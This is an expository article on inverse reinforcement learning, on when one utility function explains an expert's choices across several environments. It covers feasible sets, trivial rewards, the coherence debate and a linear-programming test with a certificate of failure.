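# When one utility function explains an expert's behaviour in several environments

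## What does it mean for one utility function to explain an expert in several environments?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what someone wants from what they do. An observer watches a doctor choose treatments, or a worker choose between job offers, and looks for a utility function (a numerical valuation of what can happen) that makes those choices the best available. Often the observer has seen the same person in more than one situation, such as the doctor before and after a new drug came out, or the worker in a boom and in a recession. The behaviour is *jointly rationalisable* if a single utility function makes the person's choices the best available in every one of those situations.

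Economists studied the question first. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed inferring a consumer's preferences from their purchases. Someone who buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another reveals a preference for the first, and a consistent consumer will not reveal the opposite preference when prices change. Each new set of prices is a new situation, so this theory of revealed preference compared behaviour across situations from the start. In 1967 Sydney Afriat published the exact condition under which some utility function fits a finite list of purchases. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the engineering version of the problem to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one can recover a quadratic cost function by watching an optimal controller. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*,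 posed the problem for machine learning, and two years later Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave it a mathematical treatment and three algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Most later work used data from one fixed environment, according to *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), and the few researchers who used several wanted to imitate the behaviour they saw. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead let the observer choose the environments to learn more about the reward. The two fields have since moved closer, and Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that a standard economic model of choice over time and a standard model in inverse reinforcement learning generate identical behaviour.

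### Environments, policies and rewards

An *environment* is everything about the expert's situation except what the expert wants. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in them, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a starting state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later steps count relative to earlier ones. Amin and Singh use the word almost the same way, to mean a Markov decision process (the usual model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty) without the reward. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of the actions, in each state. The *expert* is the person or system whose policy the observer sees. This is the conventional term in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), and it does not imply that the behaviour is good.

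The expert supposedly maximises the expected value of some utility function. Most of the literature works with a particular kind, a *reward function* r, which assigns a number r(s, a) to taking action a in state s and adds the numbers up over time:

r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

A policy is *optimal* when no other policy in the same environment has a higher expected total.

Suppose a worker decides each year whether to stay in an old job or leave permanently for a new one. A year of staying is worth 1, the year of the move is worth 0, and each year in the new job is worth c. With a discount factor γ = 0.9, staying forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 and leaving at once is worth 9c, so leaving is optimal if c is at least 10/9. With γ = 0.5, staying is worth 2 and leaving is worth c, so c must be at least 2 for leaving to be optimal. The discount factor can count as part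 of the environment, even though patience seems to belong to the person, because a factor of 0.5 can equally represent a situation where each year there is an even chance that both jobs disappear.

### Expected reward as an inner product

A policy's *occupancy measure*, d(s, a), gives a simpler way to write the sums above when chance is involved. It is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with each time at step t weighted by γᵗ. For the worker with γ = 0.9, the policy of staying has an occupancy of 10 for staying in the old job and 0 for everything else. The policy of leaving at once has an occupancy of 1 for the move and 9 for the new job.

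To get from here to expected reward, start with a single step. The expected reward at step t is the sum, over all states and actions, of the probability of being in s and doing a at that step, times r(s, a). Multiply by γᵗ and add over all steps. Since r(s, a) does not depend on t, one can collect all the terms that contain it, and what multiplies it is the discounted sum of those probabilities, which is d(s, a). So

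expected total reward = Σ r(s, a) d(s, a) = r · d,

the inner product of the reward function and the occupancy measure. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, and Kang as well, multiply d by 1 − γ so that its entries add up to one. This rescales every policy's total by the same factor and leaves the ranking alone.

The formula separates the two ingredients of the problem. The environment fixes which occupancy measures are attainable, and the reward function attaches a price to each entry. Two policies that differ only in states they never reach have the same occupancy measure, so for present purposes they are the same behaviour. And to compare the expert with an alternative one needs only the *occupancy difference*, the expert's occupancy measure minus that of the alternative. The expert's policy is optimal under r exactly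 when

r · (d_expert − d_alternative) ≥ 0 for every alternative policy.

The *optimality gap*, the amount by which the expert falls short of the best policy under r, is then zero.

### The feasible set

Reinforcement learning looks for an optimal policy given a known reward, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from observed behaviour. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell wanted to use it to model how people and animals learn, and to obtain a reward for training an artificial agent. They held that a reward function often describes behaviour far more compactly than the policy does.

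They began by characterising all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. Researchers now call this collection the *feasible set*. It has a simple shape, because each alternative policy contributes one inequality that is linear in r. Even that long list is more than the observer needs. For rewards that depend only on the state, the theorem of Ng and Russell, in the form Amin and Singh give it, requires for every action a

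(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward of each state, P_π holds the transition probabilities under the expert's policy and P_a those under action a. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹ R is the long-run value of each state for someone who follows the expert's policy. The inequality therefore compares where the expert's action leads with where a would lead, and requires that switching to a for one step and then going back to the policy never pays. If no such one-step switch pays, no more elaborate departure does either. (This version asks for optimality from every state, whereas the inner-product version asks for it from the starting state. They can disagree only about states the expert never reaches.)

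The feasible set is usually large. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and treated it as the main difficulty. To address it, they chose the reward that most clearly separates the expert's policy from other policies. This choice is a heuristic, since the data are equally consistent with every reward in the set.

### Several environments and a stated class

The observed policy in each environment has its own feasible set. Amin and Singh, and later Lazzati and Metelli (2025) in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, define the feasible set for the whole collection as the intersection of these sets. The policies are jointly rationalisable when the intersection contains at least one utility function from a class stated in advance. In the worker example, if the worker leaves the old job when γ = 0.9, c is at least 10/9, and if the same worker stays when γ = 0.5,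 c is at most 2. Any c between those values explains both decisions, even though they seem to conflict.

The definition has to specify which utility functions are allowed, because a wide enough class can explain anything. If the reward could depend on the environment, for example, a separate reward could explain the expert's behaviour in each one. Authors therefore restrict the class, for different reasons. Amin and Singh allow rewards on states only. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues for this restriction on the grounds that the same action can lead to different states in different environments, so a reward attached to the action would not mean the same thing in each. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, follows economists in requiring utility to rise with every good, which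 excludes a utility function that assigns the same value to everything.

Lazzati and Metelli widen the class in one direction. They take the reward as known and let the expert apply an increasing function to the total reward, so that the expert can be cautious or bold about risk. They asked 15 members of a laboratory to describe their choices in a five-step problem with money at stake, and 10 chose actions based on both their state and how much they had already collected. A reward function on states and actions can explain this only by making the different actions equally good. A utility function in the wider class can make each action the better one at the level of winnings where people chose it. The sample is small, but the example shows that ruling out a common reward function does not rule out a common utility function.

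A utility function rationalises a policy *weakly* if the policy is among the best, and *strictly* if the policy is better than every policy that behaves differently (that is, has a different occupancy measure). Joint rationalisation is strict when one utility function strictly rationalises the expert's policy in every environment. Suppose an expert faces the same two options twice and picks a different one each time. A utility function that rates the options equally weakly rationalises both choices, but no utility function strictly rationalises both. If an expert randomises between actions, no reward function can strictly rationalise its policy, because the value of a mixture is an average of the values of the unmixed policies, so at least one of them does at least as well. The weak form is easier to satisfy, and even the reward function that is zero everywhere satisfies it, since all behaviour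 is optimal under that function.

### Two choices that no single valuation explains

In the following example, no single utility function within a natural class explains the expert in all the environments. The three possible outcomes are nothing, which is worth 0, a small prize worth x, and a large prize worth 1. In each environment the expert makes one choice and an outcome follows one step later, so discounting affects all the options equally and doesn't change which is best.

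In environment A, the expert chooses the small prize for certain over a 90% chance of the large one. The gamble is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so this choice is optimal only if x is at least 0.9. In environment B, the expert chooses a 50% chance of the large prize over the small prize for certain, which is optimal only if x is at most 0.5. Either choice can be explained alone, the first by caution or by liking the small prize nearly as much as the large one, and the second by not caring much for the small prize. But no number is both at least 0.9 and at most 0.5, so the intersection is empty.

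Risk aversion does not resolve the conflict. Because x is a utility, not a sum of money, a dislike of risk already shows up as a high x, and x would still have to be high in A and low in B. Adding a fixed utility g for the thrill of taking a gamble does not help either, because the conditions become x ≥ 0.9 + g and x ≤ 0.5 + g, which still cannot both hold.

In this example, the occupancy of an outcome is its probability. The differences in occupancy show how much of the conflict depends on the values 0 and 1.

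| Expert's choice minus the alternative | Small prize | Large prize | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment A | 1 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| Environment B | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

Any utility function that explains both choices must give a total of at least zero in each of the first two rows, and therefore in their sum. The small prize cancels in the sum, which leaves the requirement that getting nothing be worth at least as much as the large prize. For example, both choices are optimal if getting nothing is worth 1, the small prize 0.3 and the large prize 0. No utility function that ranks the large prize above getting nothing can explain both choices, so they conflict only if the observer assumes that the expert has this preference.

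### Existence, uniqueness and prediction

Discussions of inverse reinforcement learning often fail to distinguish whether a common utility function exists, whether it is unique, and whether it predicts what the expert will do next. A variation on the prize example shows how these questions differ. Suppose a different expert gambles when the chance of the large prize is 90% and takes the small prize when it is 50%. Every x from 0.5 to 0.9 explains both choices, so a common utility function exists but is not unique.

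More environments would narrow the range. If the observer offers a 70% chance, the expert's answer cuts the interval in half, and the next offer can halve it again. Amin and Singh prove a similar result for reward functions on states. An observer who can freely set the transition probabilities needs only a small, logarithmic number of experiments to determine the reward, apart from two ambiguities that no experiment can remove. A constant reward fits any behaviour, and the units and zero point are arbitrary, since the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states lead to the same choices everywhere. The literature calls this problem *identifiability*, the question of whether the observed policies determine the utility function up to changes that never affect behaviour.

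An observer can sometimes predict an expert's choice without identifying a unique utility function. If offered a 95% chance, the second expert should gamble for every x from 0.5 to 0.9, but at 70% the choice depends on x. Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utility functions can both explain the observed behaviour yet have no optimal policy in common once the transition probabilities change. However, *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions under which a reward recovered from two environments leads to an optimal policy in a third, even though the reward itself remains ambiguous.

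A prediction can be wrong even when all the candidates agree on it. If the observer has seen the first expert only in environment A, every x that fits is at least 0.9 and predicts that the expert will take the small prize in B, but the expert gambles there. In any exact conflict between two environments, every utility function that explains the expert's behaviour in one predicts the wrong behaviour in the other.

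Papers on identifiability mostly assume that a shared utility function exists. Amin and Singh suppose that one unknown reward makes every observed policy optimal, and Lazzati and Metelli assume a single utility function for all environments. Rolland and colleagues note that some tasks correspond to no reward function, but bypass the difficulty by assuming that the expert optimises one. Kim and colleagues, who intersect feasible sets across several imperfect demonstrators in one environment, assume that the data never rule out the rewards they are trying to recover. Cao and colleagues leave existence open. They study *entropy-regularised* experts, who maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness, and prove that in two sufficiently different environments the common reward "either does not exist, or is identified up to addition of a constant". Conditional theorems like these are legitimate, but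 they are not evidence that a shared reward exists.

A smaller group of authors tests whether any utility function explains the behaviour before estimating which one does. In Krishnamurthy's leading example, the observer first establishes whether a hostile radar is maximising a utility function at all. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2020), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this order more fundamental than the classical one. They study decision makers who gather evidence until they decide to stop. The cost of each observation and the quality of the evidence stay the same across environments, but the cost of a wrong decision varies. Their observer checks whether some set of costs would make each strategy at least as good, in its own environment, as the strategies the same decision maker used in the others. Passing this test is weaker evidence than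 a non-empty intersection in the sense defined above, because the environments share part of the objective and the test compares only strategies that the observer has seen.

Russell has proposed that AI systems learn human values from behaviour, and the first question for anyone who hopes to do this is whether a single utility function explains the behaviour at all. We learn a utility function rather than copy a policy so that we can apply it in situations nobody has demonstrated, which presupposes that one function was at work in the demonstrated ones. Most fitting procedures return an answer even when no utility function fits. For the first expert, a compromise value of x = 0.7, halfway between the two bounds, gets both choices wrong. Collecting data from more environments can only shrink the intersection, so it helps when too many utility functions fit but not when none does. An observer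 with an empty intersection has to widen the class of utility functions, describe the outcomes more finely, or allow that the expert misjudged the odds or was not maximising anything. A mismatch between how the observer assumes the expert chooses and how the expert does choose is called *misspecification*, and an empty intersection is one of the few signs of it that can be found from behaviour alone.

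## When is the question trivial?

An observer learns something about an expert by finding a common utility function only if the search could have failed. The search can't fail if the observer allows the all-zero reward, and several less obvious functions fit almost as easily.

### Functions that fit almost anything

Banning the zero function achieves little, because other rewards have the same effect. Choose any number φ(s) for each state and let the reward for moving from s to s′ be φ(s) − γφ(s′). The total over time is

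[φ(s₀) − γφ(s₁)] + γ[φ(s₁) − γφ(s₂)] + γ²[φ(s₂) − γφ(s₃)] + … = φ(s₀),

because all the later terms cancel. Every policy earns φ(s₀) whatever the transition probabilities, even though the individual rewards can look varied and meaningful. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call a reward function trivial when it gives all policies the same value.

A reward can also assign the same value to every action the expert uses and a lower value to the rest. Suppose an expert with three actions always takes the first in one environment, always takes the second in another, and never takes the third. A reward of 0 for the first two actions and −1 for the third weakly rationalises both policies, but it shows only that the expert avoids the third action.

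Requiring strict optimality rules out these cases, but it still allows a reward of 0 for the action the expert takes in each state and −1 for every other action. The expert's policy then earns 0 in total, which is the most any policy can earn. Any policy that behaves differently takes a different action in some state it reaches, so it earns less than 0. This argument doesn't depend on the transition probabilities or the discount factor, so it holds in every environment with those states and actions. Skalse and Abate use this reward to show that any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal for some reward function, and they call the question in that form "rather trivial". *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) makes the same point with rewards of +1 and −1.

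An expert who follows the same policy everywhere always passes the test. For example, a driver who turns left at every junction maximises a reward for turning left, wherever the roads lead. When rewards depend on states and actions, a deterministic expert can fail the strict test only by taking different actions in the same state in different environments. Otherwise, a single rule covers everything the expert does, even if the expert's policies differ in states that only one of them reaches.

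If the reward may depend on the environment's label, one reward function can still explain any behaviour, because it can assign a separate 0/−1 reward to each environment. We can include the label without noticing when we describe the outcomes. In the earlier example, the expert's two choices between a small prize and a gamble conflicted. If "the small prize when the odds were good" and "the small prize when the odds were even" count as different outcomes, they can have different values and the conflict disappears.

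Letting utility depend on the whole history has a similar effect. If the 0/−1 construction uses the history so far in place of the state, it can make any deterministic policy optimal in a single environment, including one that relies on memory. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general construction. For any utility function u on histories, the reward for each step is the amount by which that step raises u, so the rewards add up to u, apart from a constant.

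Across several environments, this makes every collection of deterministic policies pass only if the history reveals which environment the expert is in. Suppose it does not, and the expert accepts a gamble at a 90% chance of winning, refuses it at 80%, and accepts it at 70%. There are three possible histories, with utilities w for gambling and winning, l for gambling and losing, and c for taking the certain prize. The two acceptances require

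0.9w + 0.1l ≥ c and 0.7w + 0.3l ≥ c.

Averaging the other two inequalities gives 0.8w + 0.2l ≥ c, but the refusal requires 0.8w + 0.2l ≤ c. All three can hold only if w = l = c, so only complete indifference explains the choices. If the history records the odds, however, the observer can assign separate utilities in each case, and the expert passes the test.

### What makes failure possible

The test has content only if the observer decides, before looking at the behaviour, which outcomes count as the same in different environments. The observer must then decide what the reward may depend on. For example, suppose an expert is in a room with two buttons. Each button leads to a warm room or a cold room, where the expert then stays, and the wiring differs between environments. The table shows whether one reward function can strictly rationalise each pair of choices.

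| Behaviour in two environments | Reward on states | Reward on states and actions | Reward that also depends on the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left when only left leads to warmth, right when only right does | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Left in both of those environments | No | Yes | Yes |
| Left when both buttons lead to warmth, right when both lead to cold | No | No | Yes |

A reward on states cannot explain a habit that ignores its consequences. In the second row, the expert reaches the warm room in one environment and the cold room in the other, although both rooms are available each time, so the two rooms would need equal rewards. A reward on states and actions can include a preference for the left button, but that preference must be the same whatever the button leads to, which rules out the third row. These results depend on how the observer describes the states. If "in the warm room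 after pressing left" and "in the warm room after pressing right" are separate states, a reward on states can explain the habit.

A narrower class allows only rewards that are weighted sums of given features, with the same weights in every environment. Suppose three jobs offer (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2) units of pay and free time, and a worker takes the third. With weights w₁ and w₂, this is optimal only if 2w₁ + 2w₂ is at least 4w₁ and at least 4w₂. The weights must then be equal, which makes all three jobs tie, so no linear reward in these features strictly rationalises the choice. If the features were measured on a curved scale that favours balance, equal weights would make the third job strictly best. The class also excludes the 0/−1 reward, unless some combination of the features singles out the expert's actions.

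When outcomes involve money, the observer can require utility to increase with it. No such utility function can explain a choice of £5 when £10 was available on the same terms. Afriat's theorem uses a similar condition for goods. The requirement on money does not restrict attitudes to risk or trade-offs between money and other things, so the utility of the small prize in the gambling example can still lie anywhere between that of nothing and that of the large prize.

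The observer also has to deal with indifference. Normalisation fixes some of the values, such as 0 for nothing and 1 for the large prize, which excludes any explanation that treats the two as equal. A looser normalisation, such as requiring only that the rewards are not all the same, still allows the function built from φ and the one that penalises only the unused action. A stricter approach is to require a margin. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that finds the reward with the largest margin ε between the desired policies and the alternatives, and accepts it only if ε is positive. Doubling every reward doubles ε, so the size of ε is meaningful only if the observer also limits the size of the rewards.

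Requiring a margin has a drawback, because some people really are indifferent. Someone who alternates between two identical chairs, for example, fails the strict test. Neither a margin nor strict optimality excludes the 0/−1 reward, which can only be done by restricting the class of functions.

### Does every agent maximise some utility function?

Researchers in AI safety have debated the same problem under the name of *coherence*. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent to us, because an agent whose choices violate the axioms of expected utility theory can end up worse off by its own standards, and strong optimisation should remove such mistakes. Rohin Shah objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function, so the fact that an agent can be modelled this way tells us little about it. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed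 behavior* reconstructs Shah's argument as concluding that an agent that can be modelled this way need not pursue goals in the ordinary sense.

Richard Ngo, in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), largely sided with Shah and traced the disagreement to what counts as an outcome. Suppose a traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If utility depends only on which city the traveller is in, the traveller has paid $150 to end up back at the start and could have done better by staying put. If it depends on the entire trajectory, the traveller may prefer the round trip, and no observed sequence of actions can count as incoherent.

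Attaching utility to momentary states of the world makes incoherence possible, but Ngo raised two problems with it. First, it excludes reasonable goals, such as writing a book that somebody reads every year for a thousand years, because you can't tell from any single moment whether the author has succeeded. Second, nobody returns to exactly the same state. The traveller comes back older and with new memories, so strictly speaking the choices were never between the same options. We ignore such differences in practice, but no theorem requires an agent to do so. Ngo later lost confidence in these two definitions but broadly stood by the argument.

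A short theorem supports the other side. It assumes that each action leads to a known next state, that the agent always knows its state and has no other memory, and that utility depends only on the state at a fixed final time. It also assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do from every state at every time. Under these assumptions, some policies are optimal only if all final states are equally valuable.

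The simplest example is an agent that could move to any state at every step but always stays where it is. If it starts in state A, it stays there although it could have moved to B, so A must be at least as valuable as B. By the same reasoning, its behaviour when it starts in B implies that B is at least as valuable as A. This holds for every pair of states, so only a utility function that values all states equally can explain the agent's behaviour.

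The general proof works backwards from the final time. The value of a state at an earlier time is the value of the best final state that the agent can still reach from it. If the agent would choose A over B from one state, and B over A from another state at the same time step, then A and B must have equal value, and so must the final states that the agent reaches from them. If chains of these equalities connect all the final states, only a constant utility function makes the policy optimal. Otherwise, some non-constant function does too.

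Each starting state can count as a separate environment, so this is a result about joint rationalisability. A single run from one starting state would show nothing, since a utility function that favours its final state would explain it. The theorem is consistent with Shah's claim, because a reward for staying put would explain the motionless agent if intermediate steps could carry rewards. The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about which utility functions are worth considering.

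*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* concedes that Shah's argument is technically sound, but proposes comparing the lengths of descriptions. Describing a robot that twitches at random as a utility maximiser takes a longer program than describing the twitching directly, and predicts its movements no better. The 0/−1 reward has the same defect, since writing it down means writing down the expert's policy. Grace (2021) replies to Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence still exerts some pressure towards pursuing goals. That claim is about how agents develop, and it does not make a utility function fitted from an unrestricted class more informative.

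### Classes that are too narrow

With a restrictive class, the risk is instead that sensible people fail the test. Suppose a pianist wants to play a whole piece and does not care about playing the last note on its own. After playing everything before the last note, the pianist would rather play it than stop, but after skipping the middle, the pianist is indifferent. If the state records only the current place in the score, a *Markovian* reward (one that depends only on the current step) cannot represent this preference.

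Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh work out which preferences such rewards can represent. They begin with the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, under which a person with complete, transitive and suitably regular preferences over gambles maximises expected utility. If the outcomes are trajectories, these axioms allow a separate utility for each one. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add *memorylessness*, which requires the ranking of possible futures from a state to be the same however the person got there. Putting a step t in front of every future then leaves the ranking unchanged. Since the utility function is unique apart from its units and zero point, the step can only shift and rescale it:

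u(t, then τ) = r(t) + m(t) u(τ).

Here τ is the rest of the trajectory, r(t) is the shift and m(t) is a positive multiplier. The pianist's preferences violate memorylessness because the past affects whether the last note matters.

Adding up rewards requires more than memorylessness, which lets m(t) differ from one step to another. For a plain sum, m(t) must equal 1 at every step. This takes a stronger axiom called *additivity*, under which, roughly, the past can't change even how strongly the person prefers one future to another. Bowling and colleagues use a related axiom that allows multipliers between 0 and 1, which covers discounting. Another axiom, *path-obliviousness*, requires that only the starting and final states matter. The utility of a trajectory is then a number for its final state minus a number for its starting state, much as in the theorem about final states.

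Skalse and Abate prove that Markovian rewards also fail to represent several common kinds of objective, including some that combine more than one goal. A single reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several rewards only if it is a weighted sum of them. For example, suppose a worker wants to maximise whichever is lower, total pay or total free time. Except in special cases, no single Markovian reward represents this objective, because the best use of the next day depends on how much of each the worker has already had.

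Caution about the total reward creates a similar difficulty. Someone might prefer a certain total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, even though the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists represent this by applying a curved function, such as a logarithm, to the total. Skalse and Abate show that if γ is at least 0.5 and two reward functions rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, then the totals under one are a rescaled and shifted version of the totals under the other. Taking the logarithm preserves the order but does not simply rescale and shift the totals, so no reward function can have the logarithm of the original total as its own total. In a single environment where only one route leads to each state, one can still match the logarithm by choosing the rewards at the ends of the routes, but such a reward would not produce the same behaviour in a different environment.

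These theorems mostly concern the ranking of all policies, whereas an observer of an expert sees only the top policy in each environment. Someone with an objective that no Markovian reward represents may therefore still pass the test, especially when there are few environments. Abel and colleagues show how easily a suitable reward can fail to exist when several policies are supposed to be equally good. Suppose a person visits two states in turn, has the same two actions in each, and wants to use each action exactly once. If the actions don't affect what happens next, the values of the two policies that do this add up to the same total as the values of the two that don't, so if the first two are optimal, the other two must be as well. Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether some reward made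 exactly those policies optimal. In nearly all the settings they tried, some sets had no such reward, and failures were more common when the policies in a set were less alike. Because the sets were random and not based on human goals, the results are little guide to how often real people would fail the test.

Some reasonable behaviour fits no single utility function across environments, even one that depends on the whole history. Suppose a person walks from a hall into a workshop and stays there when the door opens from both sides, but remains in the hall when the door opens only from the hall side. The histories "enter and stay" and "remain in the hall" are possible in both environments. Any utility function on histories ranks them the same way in both, so it cannot strictly favour one in the first environment and the other in the second. Yet the person may just want to be able to leave.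 Skalse and Abate call such objectives *modal*, because they concern what could happen as well as what does. They prove that an ordinary reward can reproduce a modal objective in any one environment, but no single reward can do so in all of them unless the dependence on what is possible makes no difference to the ranking.

Letting utility depend on the environment in any way would explain the workshop example, but it would make the test trivial again. A more limited fix depends on why the person wants an exit. If the person wants one in case of fire, the observer can add fires to the states and their probabilities to the environment, and an ordinary reward may then be enough. If the person values the freedom to leave for its own sake, the observer can let utility depend on only one feature of the environment, whether an exit exists.

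Here too, the observer can explain the pianist by adding only a little memory to the state, a marker that shows whether the pianist has played every note so far. *Reward machines* do this systematically by attaching a small automaton to the reward to track selected past events. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an environment where reward machines can rank the policies in an order that no Markovian reward produces. Because the added memory is fixed and limited, the observer does not give every history its own utility, so other experts can still fail the test.

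## How can we test whether one utility function makes every policy optimal?

An exact test exists if the expert is fully optimal and the observer knows every policy and every transition probability. It produces either a reward function that explains all the behaviour or a proof that the chosen class contains none. The test uses only linear inequalities, because the expected reward r · d is linear in r.

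### Optimality as a list of inequalities

The expert's policy is optimal when r · (d_expert − d_alternative) is at least zero for every alternative policy. Policies can randomise, so there are infinitely many alternatives, but the observer needs to check only the deterministic ones, since a mixture is never better than the best policy in it. There are finitely many of these, but an environment with just 10 states and 4 actions has 4¹⁰, or about a million.

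Ng and Russell derived one-step inequalities in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* that reduce the number of inequalities to 30, one for each of the three actions the expert does not take in each of the 10 states. For each such state s and action a, let f(s, a) be the expert's discounted visits starting from s, minus the discounted visits from taking a once and then following the expert's policy. The inequality r · f(s, a) ≥ 0 means that, under the utility vector r, taking a once gives no more discounted utility than following the expert's policy from the start.

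To see why single departures are enough, suppose an alternative policy is in control for the first t steps and the expert then takes over. If the alternative stays in control for one more step and takes action a in state s, the visits change by −γᵗ f(s, a). Moving the handover later and later leads from the expert's occupancy measure to that of the alternative. Adding up the changes gives

d_expert − d_alternative = Σ d_alternative(s, a) f(s, a),

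where f(s, a) is zero for the expert's own actions. The weights d_alternative(s, a) are never negative. If all 30 one-step inequalities hold, the million longer comparisons therefore hold as well.

An observer who doesn't know what the expert would do in states it never reaches can use another version, which Kim and colleagues take from the theory of linear programming. It introduces an unknown number v(s) for each state and requires, for every state and action,

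v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

If the numbers v satisfy this, each v(s) is at least as high as what the best policy could earn from state s. The equation v(s₀) = r · d_expert then requires the expert to earn v(s₀) from the starting state, so no policy can earn more from there. The only information this version uses about the expert is the occupancy measure.

### One linear program for all environments

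Each environment has its own transition probabilities, discount factor and policy, and so its own vectors f. The reward r is the same in all of them. The observer can therefore put all the inequalities in one list and solve this problem:

maximise ε, subject to r · f ≥ ε for every f on the list and −1 ≤ r(s, a) ≤ 1.

This is a *linear program*, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, and standard software solves large ones quickly. The zero reward always achieves ε = 0, so the answer is never negative. If ε is positive, the solution includes a reward function that strictly rationalises every policy. If it is zero, no reward function in the class does. (When the expert leaves some states unvisited, the exact test uses the version with v(s). Each environment then has its own numbers v(s), and the margin applies only to the actions that the expert rejects in states it reaches.)

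The worker from the earlier example left the old job when γ was 0.9 and stayed when it was 0.5. In each environment the only alternative is the opposite decision, so there are two inequalities, whose coefficients are the occupancy differences.

| Worker's decision minus the alternative | Year in the old job | Move | Year in the new job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves when γ = 0.9 | −10 | 1 | 9 |
| Stays when γ = 0.5 | 2 | −1 | −1 |

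The solution assigns a reward of 2/3 to a year in the old job, −1 to the move and 1 to a year in the new job. Under these rewards the worker's decision is better than the alternative by 4/3 in both environments, and no other rewards between −1 and 1 give a larger margin.

Kim and colleagues warn that a solver may return a constant reward without the margin. Ng and Russell's own linear program instead maximises the sum, over all states, of the gap between the expert's action and the next best one, minus a penalty for large rewards. The sum of the gaps can be positive even when the gap in one state is zero, so it does not show whether a strict explanation exists. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) requires every gap to be at least 1 and minimises the total size of the rewards. This is equivalent to maximising the smallest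 gap for rewards of a fixed total size.

The observer can restrict the class of rewards by adding linear inequalities to the list, such as one that makes a large prize better than nothing. If rewards are weighted sums of features, the unknowns are the weights, and each vector contains differences in discounted feature totals. *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) uses this form for experts who work in different environments but have the same weights.

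They also avoid writing out the list, which helps when there are many states. Their algorithm starts from a guess at the weights and computes the best policy for that guess in each environment. If that policy beats the expert's by more than the guess should allow, the comparison gives an inequality that the guess violates, and the algorithm uses this inequality to choose the next guess. With a fast planning algorithm, a method of this kind runs in polynomial time. Huang and colleagues look for a policy that performs well under every reward consistent with the experts and assume that at least one such reward exists, which the same procedure can check.

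### A certificate of failure

When the program returns ε = 0, the observer can prove the failure with simple arithmetic. The proof rests on a theorem that Paul Gordan published in 1873. As it appears in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Motzkin transposition theorem*, it implies that for any finite list of vectors δ exactly one of these is true:

- there is an r with r · δ > 0 for every δ on the list;
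- there are weights w, none of them negative and not all zero, for which the weighted sum Σ w δ is the zero vector.

The test uses the differences between the expert's occupancy and each alternative policy's occupancy in every environment, leaving out alternatives that behave exactly as the expert does. One reward function strictly rationalises all the expert's policies exactly when no set of nonnegative weights, not all zero, makes the weighted differences sum to zero.

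One half of the proof is short. If the weighted sum Σ w δ is zero, then Σ w (r · δ) = r · (Σ w δ) = 0 for every r. The values r · δ therefore cannot all be positive, because that would make the left side positive.

For the other half, suppose no weighted average of the vectors is zero. Then their *convex hull*, the set of all such averages, does not contain the origin. Let p be the point of the hull closest to the origin. Every δ on the list satisfies p · δ ≥ p · p, since otherwise a small step from p towards δ would stay in the hull and come closer to the origin. As p · p is positive, the reward function r = p strictly rationalises everything.

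The weights also show how close a successful test came to failing. When they are scaled to add up to 1, no reward between −1 and 1 can achieve a margin above the sum of the absolute values of the entries of Σ w δ. With the best weighting, this sum equals the largest achievable margin. In the worker's case, weights of 1/6 and 5/6 on the two rows give (0, −2/3, 2/3), whose absolute values add up to 4/3, which confirms that the margin could not have been larger.

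A weighting that sums to zero has a simple interpretation. Treat the weights as probabilities and imagine a lottery that picks one of the comparisons. One person always receives the expert's policy in the comparison drawn, and another always receives the alternative. Both have the same expected discounted visits to every state and action. Anyone who strictly preferred the expert's policy in every comparison would have to prefer the first package to the second, although the two are identical. No choice of rewards can produce such a preference. (For consumer purchases, the counterpart is a cycle of revealed preferences.)

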